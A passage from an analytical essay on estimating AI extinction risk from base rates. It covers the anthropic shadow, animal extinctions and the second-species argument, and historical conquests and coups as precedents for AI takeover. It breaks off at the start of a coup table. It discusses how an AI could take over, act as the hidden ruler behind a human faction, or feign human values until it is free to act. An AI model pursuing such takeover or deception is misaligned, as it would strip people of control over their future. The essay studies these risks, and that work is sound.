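However dangerous the past was, anyone who studies it will find that their own species survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people who rely on observed frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate how likely the deadliest kinds of catastrophe are. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that would have left nobody to observe them.

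*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had earlier illustrated the problem with a supervolcano. If it has a 50% chance of erupting in some long period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption, then out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption and people survive the eruption in 50 others. Of the 550 worlds that still have people, only 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times that share. If eruptions always killed everyone, survivors would find no eruptions in their past, however common eruptions were.

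Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this could undermine their bound. They added to the model the point at which a species becomes able to study its own past, and recalculated the bound using only histories that reach it. In one version, a species has the same chance of reaching that point every year. Even if that chance is tiny, the bound of 1 in 87,000 loosens only to about 1 in 53,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

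The effect is small because species in a dangerous world must develop science quickly if they are to develop it at all. Suppose that extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science after a million. Nearly all species would die out first, and the few that developed science would typically do so within about 1,000 years. Their scientists would therefore find a short record of survival, and a record of 200,000 years would still be very surprising.

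The bound fails in this model only if early science is practically impossible. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, all scientists would find a survival record at least that long, regardless of the extinction rate. The researchers think such a fixed timetable is implausible, and some archaeological evidence supports this view. Signs of modern behaviour, such as art and advanced tools, appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

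Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the bound needs no correction. In one of Thomas's examples, ten people who eat a Mediterranean diet have reached the age of 100 without a fatal heart attack. Their survival is good evidence that the diet is healthy if a researcher picked them at random when they were young, but almost no evidence if the researcher went looking for centenarians. The question is which of these situations human survival resembles.

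Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the 5.5-fold figure but rejects the conclusion. Someone who already knew that the chance of an eruption was 1 in 2 should expect survivors to find eruptions in only 1 period in 11. But a forecaster starts from the record and wants to know the chance. Suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, and the forecaster is comparing a true chance of 1 in 2 with one of 1 in 11. Two effects pull in opposite directions:

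- Among histories with survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2.
- Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11.

Overall, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by a factor of about 70. The anthropic shadow argument relies on the first effect and leaves out the second.

Thomas finds the same omission in the test by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. Their adjusted formula assumes that humans survived long enough to develop science, but doesn't count that survival as evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes that evidence, he recovers the original bounds.

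This reply depends on Thomas's disputed assumption that we should match our beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people there will be. Thomas defends the conclusion by imagining a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. The Martian could clearly treat our long survival as evidence that the Earth is fairly safe, and we know the same facts about the Earth. This argument seems convincing, and even a forecaster who rejects it would have to loosen the bound by less than a factor of two, unless science could hardly have developed any earlier than it did.

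### Risks that our ancestors did not face

A more serious limitation is that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply the bound only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. They say it offers no similar guarantee about nuclear war, engineered diseases or artificial general intelligence. As with the swans seen only in Raleigh, observations made before a superintelligence exists cannot show what would happen after someone builds one.

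For a new hazard, the count of years survived has to start when the hazard appears. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) shows how much the starting date matters, using a simple formula for events that have not yet happened, which puts the yearly probability at 1/(3n) after n years. For 200,000 years, the result is about 2 in a million. For the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and Baum's paper, it is about 4 in 1,000, more than 2,000 times higher. The difference comes entirely from the shorter record, since the formula uses no information about nuclear weapons. For superintelligence, n is zero, so the formula gives no answer.

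The limited evidence on human-made risks suggests rates above the natural bound. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if only 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their most conservative bound. The 0.1% is an assumption, but the calculation shows how easily a new hazard could exceed the natural rate.

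Baum also doubts that the bound fully covers natural hazards today. A volcanic eruption now would strike a civilisation that depends on global trade and infrastructure, and the survival of scattered foragers is little evidence of how well that civilisation would cope. This is a good objection to complacency about the collapse of civilisation, Baum's main concern, but a weaker objection to a bound on extinction, because many people could survive a collapse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how the bound can still help when modern conditions make a natural hazard worse. Anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year has to explain why the risk is now at least 14 times higher than it used to be, or at least 870 times higher if the bound is based on the survival of our genus.

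*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review in *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, makes a similar division between old and new risks. It concludes that extinction from natural causes is extremely unlikely and that human-made risks are far more uncertain, with the greatest danger plausibly coming from technologies that do not exist yet. The review cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who helped derive the bound on natural extinction risk and also gives unaligned AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming century. The bound is consistent with Ord's AI estimate but does not support it. ÓhÉigeartaigh regards estimates like Ord's for AI as partly guesswork.

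The review also describes a human-made risk that the natural record does help assess. Some people feared that collisions in particle accelerators could destroy the Earth, but cosmic rays have long collided at much higher energies without doing so, which is some evidence that accelerators are safe. We have no comparable natural evidence about superintelligence. The nearest natural equivalent may be the spread of humans, which endangered other species.

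The survival record has some indirect bearing on the last of the three stages, from loss of control to extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across a very wide range of environments, and overcome people's ability to respond. This is a reason not to assume that every disaster would do so. But a superintelligence might look for survivors or anticipate what they will do, unlike an ice age or an eruption.

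### Whether a long record should lower every prior

A more modest argument is that about 2,000 centuries have passed without human extinction, so the prior for extinction in this century should be very low. The writer Freddie deBoer extends this argument to all supposed turning points in history. He argues that a 100-year lifetime is only 0.03% of humanity's 300,000-year history, so it is unlikely to contain the most important period.

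Alexander (2024) replies in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the answer depends on what the events are spread over. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over time, so 0.03% is the right figure for the largest one. But about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, and Alexander estimates that about 15% of technological progress has happened in deBoer's lifetime. Progress seems a better measure than calendar years for the danger from a new technology. None of these shares is a probability of extinction, and Alexander admits not knowing how to turn the 7% into one.

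A low prior on living at an important time can even make extinction look more likely. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) examines an argument for this. If humanity survives for millions of years, the people who brought it through a dangerous century will have been among the most important who ever lived. If it dies out soon, they will have had far less influence. Someone who thinks it very unlikely that we are so important should therefore become more confident that humanity will end soon. Mogensen thinks there is a way to resist this conclusion.

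Another way to lower the prior is to count failed warnings. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that so many people have expected technology to destroy civilisation that some common social pattern must be at work, whatever the merits of each prediction. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* responds to a similar argument by Ryan Briggs with the survivorship objection that nobody would be left to record a warning that came true. If Thomas is right, that objection is weak, and failed warnings are evidence against new ones.

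How much evidence past warnings provide depends on which ones count. Including religious prophecies would make the record very long, but they have little in common with arguments about AI. Freitas Groff (2023) uses the much narrower class of "plausibly alleged" extinction threats. If 20 such threats had all passed, the estimated chance of extinction from the next one would range from 0.2%, for a forecaster who began with even odds that such threats can never cause extinction, to 4.5% under Laplace's rule. Even the lowest estimate is above the 0.11% per century that comes from 200,000 years of survival. But nuclear war and engineered pandemics are still possible, so it is too early to count the warnings about them as failures.

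## Animal extinctions caused by humans and the second-species argument

Many species that encountered humans have died out. Some researchers see this as the closest precedent for superintelligence, because humans are the only known newcomer far more capable than everything else alive. Their "second-species argument" is that AI more capable than humans would have the same relation to us that we have to other animals, and that this would be dangerous for us. Because so many species died out, this history seems to offer a base rate of extinction well above zero, unlike the record of human survival.

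### The argument step by step

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces the passage. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell connects the question to Alan Turing's 1951 remark that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

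AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets the reasoning out as premises:

1. Humans dominate other animals, to the point of driving some extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. Any new "species" that surpasses us in these abilities would therefore take control of the future away from humans, and most of what could make that future good would be lost.
3. AI will become that species.

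The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which generalizes from a single historical case. The premise also assumes, without a separate argument, that losing control leads to losing nearly everything of value.

Richard Ngo, who gave the argument its name, fills in some of the missing steps in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He argues that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen: people will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans, the systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with ours, and the systems will gain control of humanity's future.

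The claims about agency and goals need no defence in the gorillas' case, because humans plainly have goals that sometimes conflict with a gorilla's. For AI, Ngo has to argue for both claims from the way developers train it. His reasons, in the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, are that many training environments reward pursuing goals, and that human desires are too complex for existing methods to instil reliably. Animal extinctions provide no evidence on either point.

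In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, called the analogy "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. AI Impacts gives a similar example with elephants and moths. An advantage in intelligence apparently has to be of a certain kind, or pass some threshold, before it brings control over other species.

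It is also unclear how much of human dominance comes from individual intelligence. Carlsmith notes that a single uneducated human, without tools, would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People depend on techniques that earlier generations worked out and passed on. If human power comes mainly from culture, an AI system would need access to that culture, which is not very hard to get for systems that learn from human writing.

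### An illustration or a base rate

In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith calls the second-species argument the most succinct argument for AI risk and considers it useful as an intuition pump, an example that makes an idea easier to grasp. When there are only two sentences to explain the risk, Carlsmith often says something like "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans."

Carlsmith estimates the probability of catastrophe without using the comparison to chimpanzees. The 2021 report gave a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% a year later. Carlsmith reached the original figure by assigning subjective probabilities to six premises, such as that people will have strong incentives to deploy dangerous systems.

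A single example is enough to illustrate the second-species argument. Gorillas show that one kind of agent can end up at the mercy of a stronger one that bears it no malice, and this would be true even if humans had treated every other species well. Estimating a base rate also requires a reference class. Biologists have good data on extinctions, but the data do not determine which species belong in that class.

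### The share of species lost

Species also die out without human help, so any count of extinctions has to be compared with a background rate. The mammal figure from the previous section, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is among the highest estimates. *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* gives a range of 0.1 to 1 for fossil marine invertebrates. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) cites a mean of about 0.25 for North American mammals over the past 66 million years. At that rate, about 0.01% of species would disappear in 500 years, 1% in 50,000 years and 3% in 126,000 years.

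Megafauna, usually defined as animals over about 45 kg, suffered the heaviest losses. *Regional patterns of postglacial changes in the Palearctic mammalian diversity* gives estimates for Africa, the Americas and the Palearctic (Europe, northern Asia and North Africa). *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that Australia lost every land species of 50 kg or more. Andermann and colleagues counted mammals of all sizes and found that there were 6,065 species 126,000 years ago and 5,714 today.

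For recent centuries, the main source is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which records extinctions since 1500. In August 2025, it listed 927 species as extinct out of roughly 170,000 assessed, according to a comment on Raemon's *How many species has humanity driven extinct?* (2025). The IUCN is cautious about declaring a species extinct, because conservationists may then stop protecting any last survivors. Its count therefore excluded another 1,381 species that were probably extinct.

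The table applies the mammal background rate to every class, which gives only a sense of scale for birds and other groups.

| Class | Share lost | Expected from the background rate | How much of the loss researchers attribute to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other human species, since modern humans spread from Africa | 100% | 1–2% | Unknown |
| Australian land animals of 50 kg or more | 100% | 1–3% | Most, after long dispute |
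| South American megafauna (genera) | 80% | 1–3% | Most |
| North American megafauna | 69% | 1–3% | Most, perhaps combined with climate change |
| Palearctic megafauna | 37% | 1–3% | Much of it, but climate has its best case here |
| African megafauna | 25% | 1–3% | Uncertain |
| All mammals, past 126,000 years | 6% | 3% | Most |
| Birds since 1500 | 1.5% | 0.01% | Nearly all |
| Mammals since 1500 | 1.4% | 0.01% | Nearly all |
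| All species assessed by the IUCN, since 1500 | 0.5% | 0.01% | Nearly all |
| Living great apes | 0% | – | – |

The answer ranges from 0% to 100% depending on the row, and a forecaster could defend choosing almost any of them. Other human species resembled us most closely, but scientists know of only a handful. Large mammals, like us, breed slowly. A forecaster who wanted to avoid picking favourable cases might prefer the broadest class, all species.

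Some of the extreme figures result partly from how the classes are defined. "Living great apes" must give 0% because the class excludes extinct species. Svenning and colleagues list several orangutan species among southern Asia's prehistoric extinctions, so counting great apes from an earlier date would give a higher figure. All surviving great ape species are endangered or critically endangered. "Other human species" has the opposite problem, because if another had survived, people might not be using this history to illustrate the danger of meeting a more capable rival.

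Choosing a biological group that humans belong to does not help either. Humans belong to the genus *Homo*, which is nested within the great apes, the primates and the mammals. Excluding humans, the share of species lost is 100% for *Homo*, 0% for living great apes, 5% for primates and 6% for all mammals. Following Hans Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, we would probably choose the primates. But most primates are much smaller than humans, and Andermann and colleagues find that the primate extinction rate stayed low until about 7,000 years ago. Elephants and their relatives, another order of mammals, fell from 17 species to two.

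Estimates for a single row can vary widely. The 0.5% for all assessed species counts only confirmed extinctions, and adding the 1,381 probable ones raises it to about 1.4%. *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* also cites an estimate that 150,000 to 260,000 of the two million known land species, or 8% to 13%, have died out in the past 500 years, but notes that this may be too high. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (2025) finds that fewer than 1% of genera have disappeared in most major groups, with heavier losses among birds and mammals.

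### How much of the loss humans caused

The evidence that humans cause extinctions is clearest for recent centuries. Eighty mammal species have died out since 1500. For about 5,800 species over 500 years, that is about 28 extinctions per million species-years. Even the highest background rate, 1.8, would have produced only about five extinctions in that time.

The timing of prehistoric extinctions is strong evidence that humans caused them. Svenning and colleagues date most of the Australian extinctions to between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. In the Americas they began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, while large animals survived on Madagascar until about 1,000 years ago and in New Zealand until about 600 years ago. These dates broadly follow the spread of people and are hard to explain by a worldwide change in climate. Elephants and their relatives had also survived many severe climate swings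 during 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America before they vanished from both.

The geography of the extinctions also suggests that humans caused them. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) divided the world into 229 regions and calculated the share of large mammals each had lost. Uruguay had lost the largest share, 78%. The paper then grouped the regions by whether humans had evolved there, older human species had lived there, or modern humans were the first humans to arrive. This grouping explained about 64% of the variation in losses, while changes in temperature and rainfall explained about 20%.

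Andermann and colleagues used human population size to predict the number of surviving mammal species over time, and matched the record with 96% accuracy. A model with a constant extinction rate scored 59%, which makes the 96% less impressive, and one based on global temperature scored only 64%. Human population and extinctions both rose over the period, so anything else that grew similarly would also have fitted well. The regional comparison is better evidence because it does not depend on a single worldwide trend.

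Some researchers give climate a larger role. Barnosky, Koch and colleagues argued in *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* (2004) that in some places hunting was not the only cause, and that human pressure combined with climate change determined when and where animals died out in the Northern Hemisphere. Later work has mostly strengthened the evidence that humans caused the extinctions, but a forecaster might still discount the Palearctic figure more than the Australian one.

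The cause of extinction is least certain for the other human species, the class with the 100% figure. Neanderthals and Denisovans both disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory. Modern humans also had children with both, and many people alive today carry some of their DNA. Violence, competition for food, disease, small populations and absorption into larger groups could all have contributed. In the discussion of extinction counts, Raemon suggests that modern humans may simply have reproduced more successfully, which is not quite the same as driving another species extinct. Using the 100% figure to estimate AI risk assumes that modern humans caused these extinctions, which archaeologists have not settled.

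### One newly dominant species

Counting thousands of affected species makes the evidence about AI risk look far stronger than it is. A hospital with records of 6,000 operations by one surgeon can precisely estimate the death rate among that surgeon's patients. But the records are little help in predicting the rate for a new surgeon, because they contain no information about how much surgeons differ. Similarly, the 6,065 mammal species in the record were all affected by humans, so they are good evidence about what humans do to other mammals but little evidence about what a superintelligence would do to humans.

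Statisticians have a formula for this problem. Let *ρ* be the share of the variation in outcomes that depends on which newcomer is dominant. Then *n* affected species carry as much information about newcomers in general as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 6,065 mammals are worth about ten cases. If it is 0.5, they are worth two, and if it is 1, they are worth one. Adding more species barely helps, since the result can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Nobody can estimate *ρ* from this record, because that would require at least two dominant newcomers to compare. But AI could differ from humans in what it needs and wants, how it reproduces and who designed it, so *ρ* is probably large.

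The separate arrivals of people in Australia, the Americas and various islands count as one case, because they all show how the same species affected different animals. Earlier human species may be a partial exception. Svenning and colleagues describe emerging evidence that some of them had begun to reduce the number of large animals in Africa and Eurasia before modern humans spread. But they came from the same lineage as us and had similar needs, so they hardly count as an independent case.

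The evidence about newly dominant species is therefore close to a single trial, the rise of humans. If that trial counts as a catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 2/3 probability of catastrophe in the next trial, and the Jeffreys prior gives 3/4. If it doesn't, the probabilities are 1/3 and 1/4. Forecasters could still disagree about which case applies, depending on how they define a catastrophe. The other human species all died out, but about 94% of mammal species survived.

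Forecasters could also disagree about the number of trials. Other animals were the most intelligent on Earth before humans, presumably including some early ape and, before it, some other mammal. If a forecaster counted twenty such species, including humans, and only humans caused a catastrophe, Laplace's rule would give a probability of 2/22, or 9%. A defender of the second-species argument could reply that the earlier animals don't belong in the class, because none of them had language or technology that accumulated over generations. This objection is reasonable, but it depends on a theory about why humans became dangerous, so the forecast would then rest mostly on the inside view.

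### Objections from biology

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers reject the comparison with animal extinctions altogether. They argue that superior intelligence does not decide whether one species wipes out another. Their example is the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when plants spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere. This may have helped to cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* also puts the loss at 75% of species, spread over 2 to 29 million years.

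The plants show that a species can cause extinctions without intelligence. This does not contradict the second-species argument, which is that a large enough advantage in intelligence gives one species power over others. The example is not reassuring either, because the plants caused extinctions as a side effect of growing.

Human-caused extinctions offer Richards and colleagues a better example. Andermann and colleagues estimate that mammal species are now going extinct about 1,600 times faster than 126,000 years ago. There is little sign that individual humans have become much more intelligent since then, but their population, tools and farming have grown enormously. Intelligence made this growth possible, but it took a very long time to have its full effect. The delay might be shorter for AI, since people can copy software quickly and the tools already exist.

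Richards and colleagues also object to treating evolution as a contest for dominance. They argue that species depend on one another and that natural selection often favours cooperation. AI relies on humans for energy, raw materials, chips and network equipment. A superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to preserve us, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen.

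Dependence gives the stronger party a reason to keep the weaker one alive, but it does not leave the weaker one in control. Humans rely on cattle for food, for example, and have made them extremely numerous, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. If AI systems needed people in the same way, extinction would be less likely, but people could still lose control of their future. The objection therefore applies mostly to the last of the three stages.

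The argument also depends on how long AI needs human labour. Richards and colleagues name three ways in which one species has driven another extinct: competing with it for resources, hunting it, and changing its environment. They say that none of these applies to current AI. They accept that a superintelligence might decide humans were superfluous if machines ran every mine, power station, chip factory and shipping route. But they expect full automation to take a long time, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they say people could intervene at each major step. To stop a superintelligence from manipulating people into doing the physical work, they would rely on the kind of training and software that people now use against phishing. This seems a weak defence against a system far more capable than any human fraudster.

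*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies to the general argument from checkpoints and two other common objections, and concludes that none gives a compelling reason to discount the risk. This seems right about checkpoints. They protect people only if someone notices the danger in time and is willing to stop, and each step towards automation is likely to be profitable for whoever takes it. Countries and companies that fear falling behind may also be reluctant to wait. Such a reply supports taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that animal extinctions can be used to estimate its probability.

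### Humans choose how to build AI

People decide what data to train an AI system on, which behaviour to reward, how to test the system and whether to release it, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. Carlsmith considers this difference the more important weakness in the analogy, though he adds that such control may not be enough to produce the outcomes we want. In the 2024 essay he makes the same point about comparisons with an alien invasion, since with AI "we get to build the aliens in question".

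*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) explains how training could make AI unlike any rival species. A system that learns from human examples may acquire values close to human ones, and people already live with others whose values differ slightly from theirs. If training reproduces human values as accurately as image models reproduce faces, the remaining difference may be tolerable. Grace adds that this could fail if there are too few examples, or if training accidentally produces a system that understands its situation and pretends to share human values until it is free to act on its own.

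This difference between AI and animals is a reason to adjust a base rate downwards, but nobody knows by how much. Estimating the adjustment would require comparing how often designed newcomers turn on their designers with how often undesigned ones harm their neighbours. The closest data come from domestic animals. Humans have bred dogs, horses and cattle for thousands of years, and none of these species has taken control from its breeders. But none of them was more intelligent than its breeders, so they are safe for a reason that would not apply to superintelligence.

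Forecasters might also adjust for how suddenly the newcomer arrives. Sandom and colleagues discuss the idea that African animals fared better because they evolved alongside humans, whereas animals in Australia and the Americas met skilled hunters with no experience of them. On this view, people who live with gradually improving AI would be more like the African animals. But the African record has other possible explanations. Earlier human species may already have eliminated the most vulnerable animals, or disease may have kept human numbers down. African animals also had far longer to adapt than people are likely to have with AI.

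### Losing land and numbers without dying out

Counts of extinct species leave out most of the harm humans did to the species that survived. Bergman and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used the genomes of 139 living species of large mammal to estimate how their populations had changed. They found that numbers had fallen in 91% of the species, with the largest animals declining the most, and estimated that the total number of large animals has dropped by 92% to 95% over the past 50,000 years. *Circling the drain* makes a similar criticism of modern figures. It cites a count of only 338 confirmed vertebrate extinctions since 1500, but far more species have lost local populations.

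Gorillas are in this position. They have not died out, but Russell's point does not require extinction. People decide how much forest gorillas keep and whether anyone protects them from poachers. Their future could improve a great deal if people cared more about them. Some animals in Europe have recovered this way, without regaining any power over what happens to them. Svenning and colleagues report that the European bison population has grown by more than 16,000% since the 1960s, and the wolf population by more than 1,800%, which they attribute to greater tolerance among people.

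A forecaster can use the second-species analogy at two of the three stages, but the amount of evidence differs greatly between them. The analogy has no bearing on whether anyone will build a superintelligence, because it assumes that a more capable newcomer already exists. For the loss of control, the evidence is a single case. Humans gained control over most other large animals, but those animals had not designed humans.

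The extinction figures in the table estimate the final stage, the chance of extinction once control is lost, because each species listed already lived in a world where humans were becoming dominant. In the earlier illustration, the chance that someone builds a superintelligence is 50% and the chance that humans then lose control is 20%. With those numbers, a 0.5% chance of extinction at the final stage gives an overall extinction risk of 0.05%, while a 100% chance gives 10%, so the choice of reference class alone changes the result by a factor of 200.

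The table also doesn't show how long extinction would take. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates that the large animals there disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived. In New Zealand, hunters probably wiped out the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, within about two centuries. Both cases count as total losses, but a forecast limited to the first hundred years after people arrived would have covered almost none of the Australian extinctions.

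## Conquests, coups and power transitions as precedents for takeover

An AI takeover would probably involve a struggle that humans could win or lose. Some people therefore argue that forecasting a takeover is partly a geopolitical problem, and that experts on politics and war should have a say. They are partly right, because people who build AI systems know a lot about what the systems can do but have no special knowledge of how governments respond to threats, how alliances form or why wars end. However, people might hand control to AI gradually without any struggle, and base rates work in geopolitics largely because the actors change so slowly. Even so, history has many cases in which a small group took power from a much larger one. The losers were people who could plan, negotiate and fight back, so these cases may be better evidence about the loss of control than animal extinctions are.

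### Conquests by small forces

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote an essay arguing that an AI system might take over even if it were much weaker than the rest of the world combined. His evidence is three sixteenth-century conquests, in which Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque defeated far larger powers.

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the emperor hostage and tried to rule through him, but in 1520 the city's people rose up and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. The Spaniards returned and took the city in 1521 with between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies and about 1,000 Spanish troops, who made up roughly 1% of the army.

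Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, took him hostage and gave orders through him. A later revolt wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital, and Spain did not fully control the region until 1572. Afonso, a Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean, usually had about 1,000 European soldiers and set out to seize ports rather than whole empires. His enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did.

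In this analogy, the conquerors stand for the AI. Kokotajlo suggests that AI advisers could help one human faction defeat another and might be the real rulers by the end of the conflict, so a takeover might not look like a war between humans and robots. If the Aztec empire had five million people, Cortés's men were outnumbered 10,000 to one, and the same ratio today would put about 800,000 against the whole world. AI systems might not be outnumbered at all. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, estimates that AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system by 2030, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

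These conquests are relevant mainly to the last step of the second stage, loss of control. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that AI systems would take over if they had already escaped control, sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. Kokotajlo thinks this estimate is too low and attributes it to the simple model of conquest.

### Disease, technology and experience

The relevance of the conquests to AI depends on why the conquerors won. Critics of the essay think disease was the main reason. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, part of a history textbook, gives smallpox as much weight as military resources and strategy in the fall of Tenochtitlán. In the Inca empire, an epidemic that was probably smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir a few years before Pizarro's conquest. Their deaths led to the civil war. If disease decided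 the outcome, the conquests are a warning about AI systems that could engineer a pandemic, but much weaker evidence that a small force with a modest advantage can take over.

Kokotajlo replies that Cortés had already captured the emperor and found allies before smallpox arrived, that the disease killed those allies too, and that Afonso won without any epidemic. Population figures also seem to support this reply, since even if disease had killed nine in ten of five million Aztec subjects, 1,000 would have survived for each of Cortés's original men. But a society that loses most of its people may weaken by more than that proportion, because it can also lose its commanders, its harvests and its ability to organise a defence.

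People also disagree about how much technology mattered. Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans had better weapons, but not overwhelmingly better, and that they also had more experience of conquest and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. In response, one reader of the essay quoted a military historian who put Native American armies thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia. In this historian's view, even a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages, because it had horses, metal weapons and disciplined infantry, and no other ships in the Indian Ocean could match Portuguese warships.

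If the historian is right, the conquests show that a small force with a very large advantage can win. This makes them more relevant to superintelligence, which would have such an advantage by definition, but weakens Kokotajlo's more surprising claim that an AI system only somewhat better than its rivals could take over.

Kokotajlo tentatively uses Japan to show why experience might matter. When an American fleet arrived in 1853 to force the country to trade, the Dutch had already told the Japanese government about the expedition, and Japan's effective ruler stayed well away from the Americans. Japan later modernised without being conquered. People today have had many warnings about AI, an advantage the Aztecs lacked, but nobody has experience of resisting a superintelligence.

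Kokotajlo based the original essay on Wikipedia articles and later read several history books. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed.

### Expeditions that failed

A sample of famous conquerors will show a high success rate. Kokotajlo denies choosing only favourable cases, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and that there was no second region like the Indian Ocean where Portugal could have failed. But several other Spanish and Portuguese expeditions of similar size failed in the same period.

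| Expedition | European force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 at first | Conquered the Aztec empire |
| Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 at first | Conquered the Inca empire |
| Afonso, Goa and Malacca, 1510–11 | About 1,000 | Captured both ports |
| Afonso, Aden, 1513 | More than 1,000 | The defenders repelled the attack |
| Juan Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | About 200 | He died of a wound and the settlers left |
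| Pánfilo de Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 300 marched inland | Four reached Mexico |
| Hernando de Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | About 600 | About half survived, with no territory to show for it |

Three of these seven expeditions succeeded, but that ratio is not a base rate because these are only well-known examples. Estimating one would need a full list, including obscure expeditions that disappeared with little record. The failure at Aden casts doubt on Kokotajlo's description of Afonso's plan as complete by 1513, because Aden controlled the entrance to the Red Sea and Portugal never closed that route for long. The successful conquerors also failed elsewhere. Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés* mentions his later expeditions to Honduras and Lower California, neither of which led to a conquest comparable to that of Mexico.

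Kokotajlo could reply that Florida had no emperor to kidnap and no central government to take over, so an invader had to defeat each community separately. This seems right, and it suggests that small forces did best where power was already concentrated. Today's world has nearly 200 states and no single ruler, which should make it harder to seize. But AI systems that governments everywhere relied on could become a similar weak point.

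Outsiders might also intervene. Another reader asked Kokotajlo why small groups so rarely take over countries today, and suggested that powerful states would punish them. In 1995, about 30 mercenaries led by the Frenchman Bob Denard seized the government of the Comoros, an island group off East Africa, and French troops removed them about a week later. No outside power could have rescued the Aztecs, and none could rescue the whole world from a superintelligence, but an AI system that began by taking over one country would have to deal with the others.

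### Coups and their success rate

Historians have no full list of conquests, but political scientists have several lists of coups. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced one of the standard datasets. It counts open and illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the head of government. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne still update the data and added an attempt in Niger in August 2026.

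The online analysis *coups and regimes* uses their data and counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. The University of Illinois Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has a larger list, which runs from 1945 to early 2026 and includes conspiracies that never became attempts. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses the Cline data for 1950 to 2021, but counts the years in which a country had any coup activity rather than separate events.

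| Source | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
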